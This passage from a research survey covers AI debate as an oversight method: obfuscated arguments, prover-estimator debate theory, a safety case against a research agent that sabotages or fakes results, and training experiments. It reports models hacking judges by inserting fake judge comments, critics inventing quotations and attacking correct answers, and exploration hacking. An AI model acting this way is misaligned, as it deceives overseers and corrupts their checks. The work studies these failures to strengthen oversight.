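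The sleeper agent's deception was intended, but it came from special training, not from an instruction in a prompt. The trigger may also have made the probe's task easier, because the probe could have detected that the model recognized the trigger without detecting anything about the bug. The RLHF model had no trigger, and it may have written code of a kind that had earned rewards, with no internal sign that the code was bad. The result is a strong reason not to test such probes only on intended deception. Debate judges, however, read the arguments and not the model's internal activity, and two flaws could look the same in the text but differ completely inside the model, or the reverse. The result is therefore weaker evidence about judges than about probes.

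In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write deliberately misleading solutions to grade-school mathematics problems. As Recchia and colleagues describe it, the method rewards a "helpful" prover for correct solutions and a "sneaky" prover for convincing incorrect ones, while a verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The training made solutions easier to check than training for correctness alone did, but with a modest loss of accuracy.

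The sneaky prover's errors resemble both crafted and learned flaws, because the researchers decide that the solution should be wrong but training determines which errors the prover keeps using. This makes the prover a better model of a trained dishonest debater than a model given a single prompt. But the game compares sneaky solutions with helpful ones, so it does not show whether trained flaws are harder to detect than instructed ones. Researchers could test this by asking a copy of the model from before training to write convincing wrong solutions, then giving those and the sneaky prover's solutions to a verifier that had seen neither.

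*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes a way to avoid the loss of accuracy. One model, the solver, is trained only to be correct, and another, the translator, rewrites its solution in a form that a weaker verifier can check. The paper proves that at equilibrium the translator's output is checkable and faithful to the original solution. In experiments, training was stable and accuracy did not suffer. If the translator is faithful, a wrong solution should keep the solver's own mistake, so the verifier would mostly face natural errors instead of errors designed to fool it. An imperfect translator might still learn to hide the solver's mistakes.

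### Whether anyone could locate the error

None of these experiments tests obfuscated arguments. In most of them, the author knew exactly where the error was, because the experimenters needed a known error to score the results.

| Errors | Did the author know where the error was? | How could someone else find or confirm it? |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading summaries | Yes, the author wrote it down | By comparing the summary with the text |
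| Inserted bugs | Yes, the contractor described it | By reviewing or running the code |
| Crafted science solutions | Yes, experts marked the first wrong step | By checking each numbered step |
| GPT-4's medical mistakes | Probably not | Clinicians described what was wrong |
| Errors after RLHF | Unknown | By reading the passage without a time limit or running more tests |
| Sneaky mathematics solutions | Unknown | By checking a short calculation |

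Recchia and colleagues told their experts that each flawed science solution should have a clear first error that other experts would agree on. This rule makes sense for a set of annotated errors, but it excludes obfuscated arguments. In McAleese and colleagues' comparison, the person who caught each natural bug had likewise described it clearly.

An argument is obfuscated only if its author doesn't know where the error is and equally capable opponents search for it and fail. Every honest mistake meets the first condition. GPT-4 presumably had not identified which part of its medical reasoning was wrong, but clinicians often could.

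In some of the results, reviewers could reject an answer without being able to say what was wrong with it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected 96% of the flawed science solutions but identified the first error in only 53%. Some of its rejections were probably indiscriminate, because it also rejected many correct solutions. The experts' labels may also be debatable, since a model that saw both the correct and the flawed version agreed with the label only 74% of the time. Even so, an honest debater who rightly rejects an answer but attacks the wrong step could still lose a recursive debate.

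Saunders and colleagues had looked for a similar gap inside a single model. They trained it both to rate whether a summary had flaws and to describe those flaws. The ratings were better than the critiques at picking out good summaries, and the gap did not shrink in larger models. In a simple two-step version of debate, in which a critique determined whether an answer was accepted, the ratings were also better at telling honest summaries from misleading ones, even when the model could choose its most promising critique from many. The model may have detected flaws that it couldn't describe. It may also have recognized the writing style of careless authors, which would improve its ratings without helping it identify a specific flaw to critique.

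McAleese and colleagues came closest to studying errors that neither side could find in an experiment with difficult programming problems. They sampled many solutions from ChatGPT until they had one that passed the tests and one that failed. Contractors then had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running any code. They found this hard, and a critique from an early critic model did not help significantly, because the critic usually couldn't spot the bug. ChatGPT had made the bugs naturally, without being told to hide anything. But finding the solutions had taken much more computing power than the critic used to check them, and the researchers suspected that this was why the critic failed. They did not test whether a critic with comparable computing power would have found the bugs.

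## What theory says about carrying a test result over to trained debaters, 2023 to 2026

A detection rate is an average over different kinds of flaw, so it can change even if the judge's skill at catching each kind stays the same. Suppose a judge catches 95% of plain slips, such as a wrong sign, 80% of arguments that shift the meaning of a word, and 30% of arguments whose flaw neither debater can locate. The table applies these invented rates to a red team (people or models instructed to defend false answers) and to two debaters trained to win.

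| Source of the false arguments | Plain slips | Shifts of meaning | Unlocatable flaws | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red team | 70% | 20% | 10% | 85.5% |
| Trained debater that often obfuscates | 20% | 20% | 60% | 53% |
| Trained debater that never obfuscates | 90% | 10% | 0% | 93.5% |

The red team's figure is 0.7 × 95% + 0.2 × 80% + 0.1 × 30% = 85.5%, which is far too high for one trained debater and somewhat too low for the other.

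### What reweighting can correct

Researchers who know the trained debater's mix of flaws can correct for the difference by averaging the red-team test's detection rates for each kind of flaw, weighted by that mix. This gives the 53% in the table.

The corrected figure may still be imprecise. In a test of 100 red-team debates, only ten would involve unlocatable flaws, and the judge would catch about three of them. Because of sampling error, the catch rate for that kind of flaw could be anywhere from roughly 11% to 60%. For the debater that often obfuscates, the overall catch rate could then be anywhere from about 41% to 71%, even if the other two rates were known exactly.

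Reweighting cannot account for a kind of flaw that the red team never produced. Suppose 75% of the red team's flaws had been slips and 25% shifts of meaning, giving a detection rate of about 91%. Against the debater that often obfuscates, slips and shifts of meaning would contribute 35 percentage points to the detection rate. The unlocatable flaws could add between 0 and 60 points, so the overall rate could be anywhere from 35% to 95%. More debates with the same red team would not narrow that range.

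The method also assumes that the judge's rate for each kind of flaw stays fixed. Training could make shifts of meaning subtler, which would make the 80% figure out of date. Someone also has to sort the trained debater's flaws into kinds, which is hardest for flaws that nobody can locate. On questions with known answers, researchers could at least count the false arguments in which skilled reviewers found no error.

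### Whether crafted flaws overstate or understate the danger

Deliberately flawed arguments may make debate look weaker than it is, because someone who knows that an answer is false can plan several moves ahead and put the flaw in the step the judge is least likely to check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post on the theory of debate, gives the example of Robert Moses, who never held elected office but drafted laws for New York State. The legislators who passed them did not realize how much power a few phrases gave him. A trained model's false answer may instead be an ordinary mistake that it has not tried to hide. Training could also fail to find a clever tactic if none of the small changes leading up to it improved the model's results.

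Crafted flaws may also make debate look stronger than it is, because training is a much longer search for winning tactics than red-teaming and runs against the actual judge. A tactic that a model uses in one of every 1,000 arguments has about an 18% chance of appearing in a red team's sample of 200, but would appear about 50 times in 50,000 training debates. It might exploit a quirk of the judge that no red-teamer would think of.

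The argument that the test overstates how hard errors are to catch is more convincing for natural errors than for debaters trained to win, because that training rewards persuasive false arguments even without any intent to deceive. In a 2024 experiment by Wen and colleagues, training that rewarded answers for looking right made a model's wrong answers harder for people to catch. This supports the argument that the test understates the difficulty, although the experiment had no opposing debater and did not compare these wrong answers with flaws written on instruction.

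The argument that a red-team test is too optimistic doesn't account for the opponent's training. An opponent who has lost to the same tactic 50 times may learn to answer it, while the honest side in a red-team test usually has little practice. For slips and shifts of meaning, training could therefore raise the detection rate above the test's. Practice helps much less against an unlocatable flaw, because the opponent still does not know which step to attack. Whether the test is too optimistic thus depends largely on whether training rewards obfuscation.

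### Why ordinary recursive debate can reward obfuscation

In some kinds of debate, obfuscation is not a problem. In the "doubly-efficient" debate that Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed in 2023, one debater writes out every step of an argument in a form that a person could check. The opponent points to one step, and the judge checks it. The honest debater needs little more computing power than solving the problem takes, and the number of steps the judge checks does not grow with the argument's length.

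A full argument that a human could check may be far too long to write. A model may answer a question quickly using rules of thumb it learned from its entire training data, and *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggests that the checkable argument might then be about as long as that data. Recursion is supposed to avoid this. If the model's argument has 1,000 steps, and each would take 1,000 human-checkable steps to justify, the full version has a million steps, but a debate that expands only one disputed step needs 2,000.

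A dishonest debater can exploit this by choosing 1,000 steps that neither side knows how to assess and making exactly one of them false. Writing them down takes 1,000 steps of work, but the opponent may have to expand every one to find the error, which takes a million steps and eliminates the entire saving from recursion.

The same imbalance affects training. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider an opponent who picks a subclaim at random in each round. With ten subclaims per round and three rounds, the opponent reaches the false one in an average of one debate out of 1,000. If the judge accepts any argument that the opponent fails to refute, training would reward obfuscation in the other 999. They call obfuscation "a likely attractor state in some settings". Their evidence is that it arose unplanned in the earlier human debates, which did not involve training a model.

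A model that has the correct answer has little reason to obfuscate if it can give a short, convincing argument for it. If the judge accepts 85% of such arguments and 70% of obfuscated ones, the model wins more often by arguing honestly. But the best honest argument may be as long and fragile as the obfuscated one. If the judge cannot tell them apart and accepts 70% of both, being right gives the model no advantage. For a model that does not have the correct answer, obfuscation may be the best chance of winning.

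The theory therefore predicts that ordinary recursive debate will shift learned flaws towards obfuscation on some questions, but it does not predict how far, and it gives no reason to expect 60% rather than 5%. Buhl and colleagues write that experiments still have to test whether obfuscated arguments emerge as predicted.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explores one remedy, in which the opponent checks whether a debater can answer the kind of subclaim it relies on. In the factoring example, the opponent multiplies two primes of its own choosing and asks a fresh copy of the debater which ranges contain a factor. Because the opponent knows the factors, it can expose a false answer. However, for some cryptographic puzzles, it is hard to produce even one example with a known solution. A commenter also asked why the copy couldn't simply answer "I don't know". The reply was that such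 an answer would count against the debater only if the judge knew that the two problems were similarly difficult, and that nobody yet knew how to define such similarity usefully.

### How prover-estimator debate changes the reward

Prover-estimator debate removes the need to find the false step. The prover, Alice, defends an answer, while the estimator, Bob, says how likely her claims are to be true. In the version that Brown-Cohen and colleagues published in July 2026, a debate goes as follows:

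1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob estimates the probability that the answer is yes. A random draw with that probability produces a "yes" or "no", and Alice gets a small opening reward if it matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's latest estimate is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob estimates the probability of every combination of true and false subclaims. A random draw from his estimates treats some subclaims as true and others as false, and a rule agreed in advance determines whether the original claim would then hold.
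4. If the result differs from Bob's earlier estimate in the direction Alice predicted, she gains in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses. Bob's gains and losses are the reverse of hers.
5. Alice chooses a subclaim for the next round. In the last round, a human judgment replaces the random draw. The possible rewards increase from round to round.

Suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten subclaims, all of which must be true for the claim to hold. Exactly one is false, but neither debater knows which. Bob knows the main claim is false, so he gives it a probability of 0%, and Alice gets no opening reward. He then says that exactly one subclaim is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, so each has a 90% chance of being true. This is consistent with his 0% for the main claim.

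Alice now has to choose a subclaim and say how Bob's 90% is wrong. If she says it is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so on average she gains nothing. Saying it is too high does no better. Under the old rules, Bob would have had to pick the false subclaim and would have failed nine times out of ten, but here he only has to be honest about his uncertainty.

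Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any strategy Alice uses, Bob has a strategy that keeps her average gains from false answers small. The proof starts with rough estimates and repeatedly corrects any error that Alice could exploit. Nobody could run this procedure in practice, because each correction uses the true answers. The proof therefore shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but it doesn't show that training will find it. The upper limit on the computing power Bob needs also grows very quickly with the number of subclaims per round. One factor in that limit is about 500 with three subclaims and about a billion with ten.

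### The stability assumption

Bob can misuse the same estimates against an honest Alice. Suppose all ten of her subclaims are true, so the main claim is too. Bob can still say that exactly one subclaim is false, giving each a 90% chance of being true and the main claim 0%. Alice loses her opening reward, and challenging a subclaim gains her only 0.1. If she has to break down the chosen subclaim in the same way twice more, Bob can shrink his error to 0.001. An honest Bob facing an obfuscated argument would give the same estimates, so no one can tell the two cases apart from the scores.

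Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that Alice's honest arguments are stable. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong. If a conclusion needs all ten of its subclaims to be true, ρ is 10, because a 10% chance of error in each can make the conclusion certain to be false. If a conclusion needs a majority of nine pieces of evidence and six support it, ρ is 3, because two of the six have to fail to overturn it.

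Lower values of ρ also make training more practical. With nine subclaims per round and three rounds, an opponent who guesses at random needs about 729 debates on average to catch one flaw. With a stability of 3, prover-estimator debate takes on the order of 27 debates to give a useful training signal.

The definition of stability in the original 2025 paper led to a mistake that made its main theorem wrong. The three authors who joined for the revision found and corrected the mistake. In the corrected version, if training comes close enough to a particular kind of equilibrium, Alice answers a fraction of more than 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly. With ε at 1%, that is more than 95%.

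The theorem's conditions are strict. With a stability of 3 and three rounds, Alice can lack a stable argument on at most about one question in 8,100, and at most the same share can have a subclaim she cannot answer. Debate might work well without meeting these conditions, but the theorem would not guarantee it. The 95% is the share of questions Alice answers correctly, not a detection rate.

### When Alice knows where the flaw is

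A commenter on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a 2025 summary by Brown-Cohen and Irving, asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is but Bob does not. Irving replied that the theory assumes the two have access to the same knowledge, as two copies of a model might. If Alice is a stronger or very different model, Bob may be unable to defend himself.

This matters for tests with crafted flaws because someone who plants an error usually knows where it is. If Alice knows which of the ten subclaims is false while Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true, she can choose the false one and say that Bob's estimate is too high. The judge then sees the error, but Alice gains 0.9 for predicting Bob's mistake. She therefore gains from a planted error that Bob can't find, but not from a flaw that neither of them can locate. A human red team could make prover-estimator debate look worse than it would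 be between two copies of a model, where Bob would share Alice's knowledge.

Prover-estimator debate also does nothing to stop Alice from changing a word's meaning between subclaims. Buhl and colleagues point out that cross-examination penalizes such inconsistency, and they hope a future protocol will combine the two. If training under prover-estimator rules removed the reward for obfuscation, learned flaws might become mostly shifts of meaning. The invented judge from the start of this section catches 80% of those, below the red team's 85.5% but well above 53%.

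### Barnes's objection

Beth Barnes and Christiano had introduced the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020. In a comment on the summary, Barnes praised the technical work but did not think it should be a "substantial update" about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for recursive methods. She also found the paper's title, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, a bit misleading and believed it was going to change, but the July 2026 revision kept it.

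Barnes saw reason to hope that obfuscation would rarely arise in practice, either because obfuscated arguments are hard to construct or because an honest debater can usually find a short, stable argument instead. She thought counterexamples were easy to find, such as a model that learns to translate without seeing translated text, but that they might be rare. She also thought the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better by combining more independent lines of evidence.

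The other hope is a protocol that can identify arguments that match the debaters' own understanding, so that the debaters would quickly know where any flaw was. The judge could then trust some long, fragile arguments without trusting obfuscated ones. Prover-estimator debate instead rejects both.

Irving agreed and said that his group hoped to run more experiments with human participants and to build datasets that test for obfuscation. He thought later experiments on debate and similar methods had been too weak to detect the problem. He and Brown-Cohen had already written in the summary that their paper did not settle whether most questions have stable arguments in practice.

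Jacob Pfau, a co-author of the 2025 safety case sketch, asked Barnes to explain. He suggested that she might already have thought of obfuscation as a threat only to completeness, an honest debater's ability to defend a true answer. Barnes confirmed this. She said that she and Christiano had asked how to tell certain honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and had never denied that a judge could stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She added that the new protocol did not solve the examples in their original post.

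Barnes's objection seems right about how useful debate will be, since nobody has shown that stable arguments are common. Pfau proposed testing this with questions about whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, where only the debaters can see the proof. The honest debater would have to argue about which proof is more natural, and it is unclear what would count as independent evidence for that.

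Her objection is less relevant to which flaws training will produce. A protocol that rejects fragile arguments removes most of the reward for obfuscation, even if it cannot detect obfuscation. But it also has a higher false rejection rate on questions where the best honest argument is fragile.

### A guarantee that covers any author

If a proof covered every dishonest strategy, its detection rate would carry over to trained debaters without any evidence about their flaws. Li and colleagues give such a proof for stable arguments. In their protocol, Bob can win by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the argument's structure. If Alice's claim is false, he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false subclaim in each round.

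With ρ at 4 and three rounds, Bob has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false claim in each debate. About 190 debates on the same claim would give him a 95% chance of catching it at least once. The 1 in 64 minimum holds whether a person planted the flaw or a model learned it, and even if neither debater knows where the flaw is. It also holds for each question, whereas the guarantee for prover-estimator debate is only an average over many questions.

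The guarantee is weak for a single debate. It also assumes that the human answers correctly when the debate reaches a simple claim, so it offers no protection against a flaw that exploits the judge. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can use human judgment only by asking questions and receiving answers. Making debate work for fragile arguments would therefore require a further assumption about how people judge.

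### Where an error rate enters a safety case

Buhl and colleagues work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Their sketch concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours at a time and then sends back something like a research paper. The main danger they consider is that it sabotages the research, for example by faking results. The developer would have to defend four claims:

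1. Training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium.
2. At any such equilibrium, the agent makes mistakes in at most a fraction ε′ of cases.
3. Continued training during deployment keeps the error rate from rising above a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. An error rate of ε is too low for the agent to cause unacceptable harm.

The last claim depends on how many harmful actions sabotage would require. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a session and needs ten bad ones to succeed. If each action has an independent 0.1% chance of being bad, the chance of ten or more is about one in ten million. At 1%, it is about 54%. But a scheming agent could coordinate its bad actions, so they might not be independent. Buhl and colleagues therefore assume that every error is as harmful as possible, and they reset the data centre between sessions to limit coordination.

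Both ε′ and ε measure how often the agent is wrong, not how often a judge notices (the detection rate). An agent that almost never gives false answers could have a low error rate even if judges caught only half of them. A detection rate of 95% would not make an agent safe if it gave false answers constantly.

The claim about equilibrium concerns trained debaters because it compares a trained model's policy, meaning how the model behaves across all debates, with every other policy it could have adopted. An instructed debater tests only one of those alternatives. Suppose the trained Alice earns an average reward of 0.80 against Bob. If an instructed Alice earns 0.60 against the same Bob, this shows only that one alternative is worse. If the instructed Alice earns 0.85, training did not reach an equilibrium, because the trained Alice could do better by changing her policy. A red team can therefore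 disprove the claim much more easily than support it, but to disprove it, the red team must earn a higher average reward than the trained model, not just win a few debates.

In the sketch, trial debates support the narrower claim that human judges do not make too many systematic errors. Red-teaming helps to show that the developer hasn't overlooked other problems. To argue that the agent's mistakes are limited, the sketch relies mainly on mathematical proofs and evidence that training has converged.

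Debate is also the final check on each paper. A version of the model trained as a checker debates the paper several times, and the developer uses the paper only if it passes every time. In the example of the debater that often obfuscates, the judge misses 70% of unlocatable flaws in each debate, so about 10% of false papers would pass five debates even if the judge's verdicts on each paper were independent. Applying the overall detection rate of 53% to every false paper would give only 2.3%. The verdicts probably would not be independent, since a flaw that is hard to find in one debate will be hard to find in the next. A false rejection rate of 15% per debate would also block more than half of the correct papers.

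Training debaters to reach an honest equilibrium may be harder than the existence of one suggests. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, point out that most earlier theory assumes the debaters already know how the judge decides. In their model, the debaters have to learn this from verdicts on one question after another. The paper constructs cases in which opposing debaters cannot learn the correct answers at all, while cooperating debaters can after a fixed number of mistakes.

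They also find that a few wrong verdicts can cause many wrong answers. In some problems, a model would need to make only 20 mistakes if every verdict were correct, but each wrong verdict can cause a number of mistakes proportional to 20. If 100 verdicts out of 10,000 are wrong, the model could make 2,000 mistakes, give or take a constant factor. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, the number of mistakes can stay much closer to the number of wrong labels.

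Buhl and colleagues expect the judge's random errors to cancel out during training and worry only about systematic ones. The two views are compatible because Lechner and colleagues allow wrong verdicts to occur wherever they do the most damage. A trained debater that had found a weakness in the judge would cause these more damaging errors, and the 1% error rate measured before training would not reflect them.

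A model might also avoid exploring strategies that would get more reward, so that training doesn't reinforce them. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking and regard the lack of a reliable defence as a major gap in their sketch. They suggest keeping Alice fixed and training Bob further as one check. If Alice's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that she wasn't avoiding better strategies. Researchers could also keep Bob fixed and train Alice further to search directly for better ways to win with false answers.

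## What debaters trained to win have learned, 2023 to 2026

In the first experiments that trained language models to debate, the models were assigned the answers they defended. Radhakrishnan's *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (2023) and Arnesen, Rein and Michael's *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) used questions from QuALITY with two possible answers. According to Kenton and colleagues, a debater in these experiments had to argue for an incorrect answer half the time. Because the answers were assigned, training could make a debater better at defending false answers but could not teach it to stop giving them.

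By 2026, researchers were training proposers that chose their own answers, as in the 2018 proposal. These experiments are the best evidence so far about the kinds of flawed arguments that models learn in training.

### Wrong answers when there was no critic

Kenton and colleagues trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The problems resembled those in a school mathematics competition, and the judge could solve about two thirds of them by itself. In the baseline runs, which had no critic, the model wrote a solution, the judge voted on it, and the votes determined the reward.

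The reward kept rising, but accuracy soon peaked and then fell. The model had learned to add fake comments from the judge or a critic to its solutions. These appeared in about 90% of solutions 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all by the 60% mark. The model also used authoritative language, relied on mathematical shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

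In one transcript, a wrong solution to the following problem fooled the judge. During the day, a boss puts letters 1 to 9 on a secretary's pile in that order, and the secretary types whichever letter is on top. At lunchtime, a colleague learns only that the secretary has typed letter 8. The task is to find how many typing orders are possible after lunch.

The proposer assumed that letter 9 always arrives next and is the first letter typed after lunch. The orders then differ only in which of letters 1 to 7 are still untyped, which gives 2⁷ = 128 orders. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or the boss may deliver it after the secretary has typed some of the others. There are 128 orders without letter 9 and 576 with letter 9 somewhere among the untyped letters, so the correct answer is 704.

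The solution then described a critic who could find no flaws and a judge who found the logic sound. The real judge accepted the solution, but the judge's explanation put letter 9 last, while the solution had put it first.

This flaw is easy to locate. A critic could point out that the secretary might type letter 7 before letter 9 arrives. The assumption about letter 9 may also have been an ordinary mistake, like those the model made before training. Training seems to have added the presentation, which discouraged the judge from checking.

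### What the critic added

In the debate runs, the same model also played the critic. The highest accuracy on problems held back from training was 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers as the reward. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts alone and training on the correct answers.

Accuracy also stayed near its peak with a critic but declined without one. This may matter more than the two extra points, because on tasks without known answers a developer can't tell when accuracy peaks and so can't stop training then.

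The difference in peak accuracy comes from four debate runs and three baseline runs. Kenton and colleagues calculated a 99.87% probability that the debate peak was higher, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. The debate runs also used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained the proposer. Slower learning may explain part of the delay before the proposer found ways to fool the judge.

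Under debate, the judge's Matthews correlation coefficient stayed stable for much longer than in the baseline. But the detection rate can change even while the coefficient stays stable. The table shows two invented judges in a test where 75% of the answers are correct.

| | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 60% | 90% |
| False rejection rate | 10% | 30% |
| Matthews correlation coefficient | 0.52 | 0.52 |

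If critics made a lenient judge strict in this way, the coefficient would not change, even though the judge would reject three times as many correct answers.

Some of the critics' objections were excellent. In one problem, two positive quantities sum to 8, and the task is to minimize their product. The proposer correctly showed that one quantity could not fall below a certain bound, but then assumed it could equal that bound. The critic explained in fewer than 100 words that no permitted numbers produce that value, and the judge agreed. The proposer's answer was about 15.86, while the true minimum is about 15.97. Someone told to plant a subtle error might have written a similar solution, and debate caught the error as intended.

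### Critics who attack correct answers

These results required a limit on how much the critic could write. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs without one, critiques grew much longer and the critic won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long answers. Accuracy then collapsed during training. They tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, and each prevented the collapse. They think judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training unless something restricts the debaters.

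The critics were still dishonest despite the limits. The usual prompt told the critic to confirm a correct solution, and the critic often did so early in training. Late in training it rarely conceded, because conceding gave the reward to the proposer. It learned to point out steps the proposer had skipped, but also to quibble about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. It sometimes wrote in capitals and claimed that a solution contained a catastrophic flaw.

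The judge could often see through this. In one debate, the proposer correctly found the two values of x that make three logarithms a geometric sequence. The critic claimed that the proposer had contradicted itself over the case where the first term is zero, and had not ruled out other values. The judge worked through that case, found the proposer's treatment correct and accepted the solution.

Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, which made it less accurate. Against this judge, the critic routinely invented quotations and falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem. Letting the proposer reply raised the weaker judge's accuracy nearly to that of the standard judge without a reply, although the proposer's replies also turned to capital letters and accusations.

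Kenton and colleagues compare their work with a similar experiment from July 2026, in which critics hacked the judge more severely. Both debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model, and the judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The proposer solved a competition problem, the critic attacked the solution, and in the longer version the proposer replied before the critic spoke again.

The proposer's solutions became more accurate throughout training. With the Llama judge, the gains from debate were between those from training without a critic and those from training on correct answers. But in the longer version, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate after about 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to use harsh, emotive language to call every solution incomplete or inadequate as a proof. It also learned to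 say at first that a solution looked correct, then denounce it in its final statement, when the proposer could no longer answer. With a stronger judge, the same thing happened more slowly.

The solutions kept improving while the judge got worse because the training compared eight attempts at the same problem, so a solution only had to do better than the other attempts. If the judge rejects every wrong solution and 90% of correct ones, a correct solution is still accepted one time in ten and a wrong one never is, so training continues to favour correct solutions.

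The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain why one judge held up better. Kenton and colleagues point out that the Qwen model could already solve most of its problems before training. When most solutions are correct, a critic has few real errors to find and must win mainly by attacking correct ones. The Qwen critics could also write up to 768 tokens per turn, several times as much as a 150-word critique. Having the last word probably doesn't explain the difference on its own, because the critic also spoke last in the two-turn debates at Google DeepMind. The Qwen results come from a single random seed, so a repeat might show a different pattern.

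How much the critics' dishonesty matters depends on the purpose of the training. Kenton and colleagues plan to use only the proposer's first answer once the model is deployed. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty, so a lie from the critic is not in itself a failure. They still consider hacking of the judge a problem. A short word limit may also keep the critic from explaining a subtle error, which the judge may then miss.

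The judge was also hard to persuade of the truth. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained only the critic, using correct answers. It learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, but it improved slowly when its reward depended on getting the judge to reach the right verdict. A critic can therefore detect a wrong answer and still fail to get the judge to reject it, even when the error doesn't resemble an obfuscated argument.

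### Planted errors disappear during training

In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues first prompted a model, the proposer, to write deliberately flawed solutions, and then trained it. They instructed it to solve each problem correctly in private and then write a convincing solution with a wrong final answer. The written solution was to contain a single subtle error, such as a wrong sign or an off-by-one count, with rigorous reasoning before and after it.

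The model was bad at this. It skipped steps, gave answers that its own calculations did not support, and sometimes revealed that its errors were deliberate with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". In one problem, the task was to find the smallest whole number n such that n and its square root, cube root and so on up to its eighth root are all different after rounding down. The proposer tried a method that found no solution, then answered 1024. The correct answer is 4096, since the seventh and eighth roots of 1024 both round down to 2.

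Even a clumsy deliberate flaw can come close to fooling a weak judge. The judge here rejected 1024, but only after calculating the eighth root incorrectly and claiming at one point that 1024 was the known answer to the problem.

As training went on, the model stopped following the instruction to plant errors and solved the problems correctly. Its accuracy peaked at about the same level as with the normal prompt. Kenton and colleagues suggest that solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a wrong answer. With the weakened judge and no critic, the model stopped following the instruction about 20% of the way through training, then began to hack the judge as the ordinary baseline model had.

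A detection rate measured on the early solutions would therefore have described behaviour that training soon removed. In the run without a critic, it would also have missed the flaws that came later. But the experiment does not show that training would remove well-made flaws, because the model rarely managed to write any. Kenton and colleagues call the experiment a relatively mild test and leave to future work the study of models that have learned to be misaligned.

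In some runs with the weakened judge, the critic also received a misleading prompt that told it to invent a flaw if the solution was correct and to defend the solution if it was wrong. The critic made up arithmetic errors and bluffed. Training did not correct this, probably because the reward encouraged inventing flaws in correct solutions, and correct solutions became more common as the proposer improved. The judge's verdicts were worse than with an ordinary critic, but the proposer's peak accuracy was roughly the same.

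### Selecting the best of many samples

Training is expensive, so some researchers imitate it by generating many arguments and selecting those that do best with the judge. Arcadia Alignment, an AI safety research group, did this in 2026 on 28 questions: programming problems, puzzles about coloured grids, and theorems to prove in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of each solution and up to 20 replies to each critique. Each question took about 52,500 model calls and cost about $500.

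A smaller model scored every debate. The researchers could then calculate what would happen if, for example, the proposer always used the best of 10 solutions and the critic the most damaging of 10 critiques. They measured whether the selected solutions were correct, unlike Khan and colleagues, who had a model pick persuasive drafts in 2024.

Without a critic, stronger selection produced programs and proofs that won more often but were less likely to be correct. With a critic, this effect disappeared and accuracy improved. A reply from the proposer improved accuracy further on the programs and grid puzzles but reduced it on the Lean proofs.

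Selecting the most damaging critique made no clear difference to accuracy. Nearly all the benefit came from having a critic at all. Arcadia Alignment could not rule out a small effect, because the estimates became noisier as the selection became stronger. A follow-up analysis suggested that extra critiques help mainly when the judge's scores are averaged over them. Selecting the most damaging of them helped very little, except on the programming problems when the proposer could reply.

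This seems to conflict with Google DeepMind's results, where preliminary runs with critics that did not learn did no better than runs without a critic. One possible explanation is that selecting the best of 50 solutions treats each question separately, so a trick that works on one question cannot spread to another. During training, however, the proposer can learn a trick that works against the same critic on thousands of questions. An untrained critic may be good enough until the proposer has learned how to get past it.

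One programming debate was about a walker that starts at the centre of a star-shaped network and moves at random until it has visited every point. The proposer had used a single example to guess a formula for the average number of steps. According to the strongest critique, the correct average for a star with two points around the centre was 4, but the formula gave 6. The judge's score for the program then dropped to zero.

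The formula is indeed wrong for this star, but the correct average is 5. The walker needs one step to reach the first outer point and, on average, four more to reach the other. A weaker critique had tried the same star, calculated 6 and concluded that the formula worked. The successful critique also contained an arithmetic error, but the error did not change the verdict. This critique counts as a success in a detection rate, although the critic was partly lucky.

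In the other debate, even the strongest critique failed. The program looks for the cheapest combination of two types of machine that can process a given number of items. It uses a search method that works only if the cost falls to a minimum and then rises. The critic correctly identified this method as the flaw but could not find an input that made the program fail.

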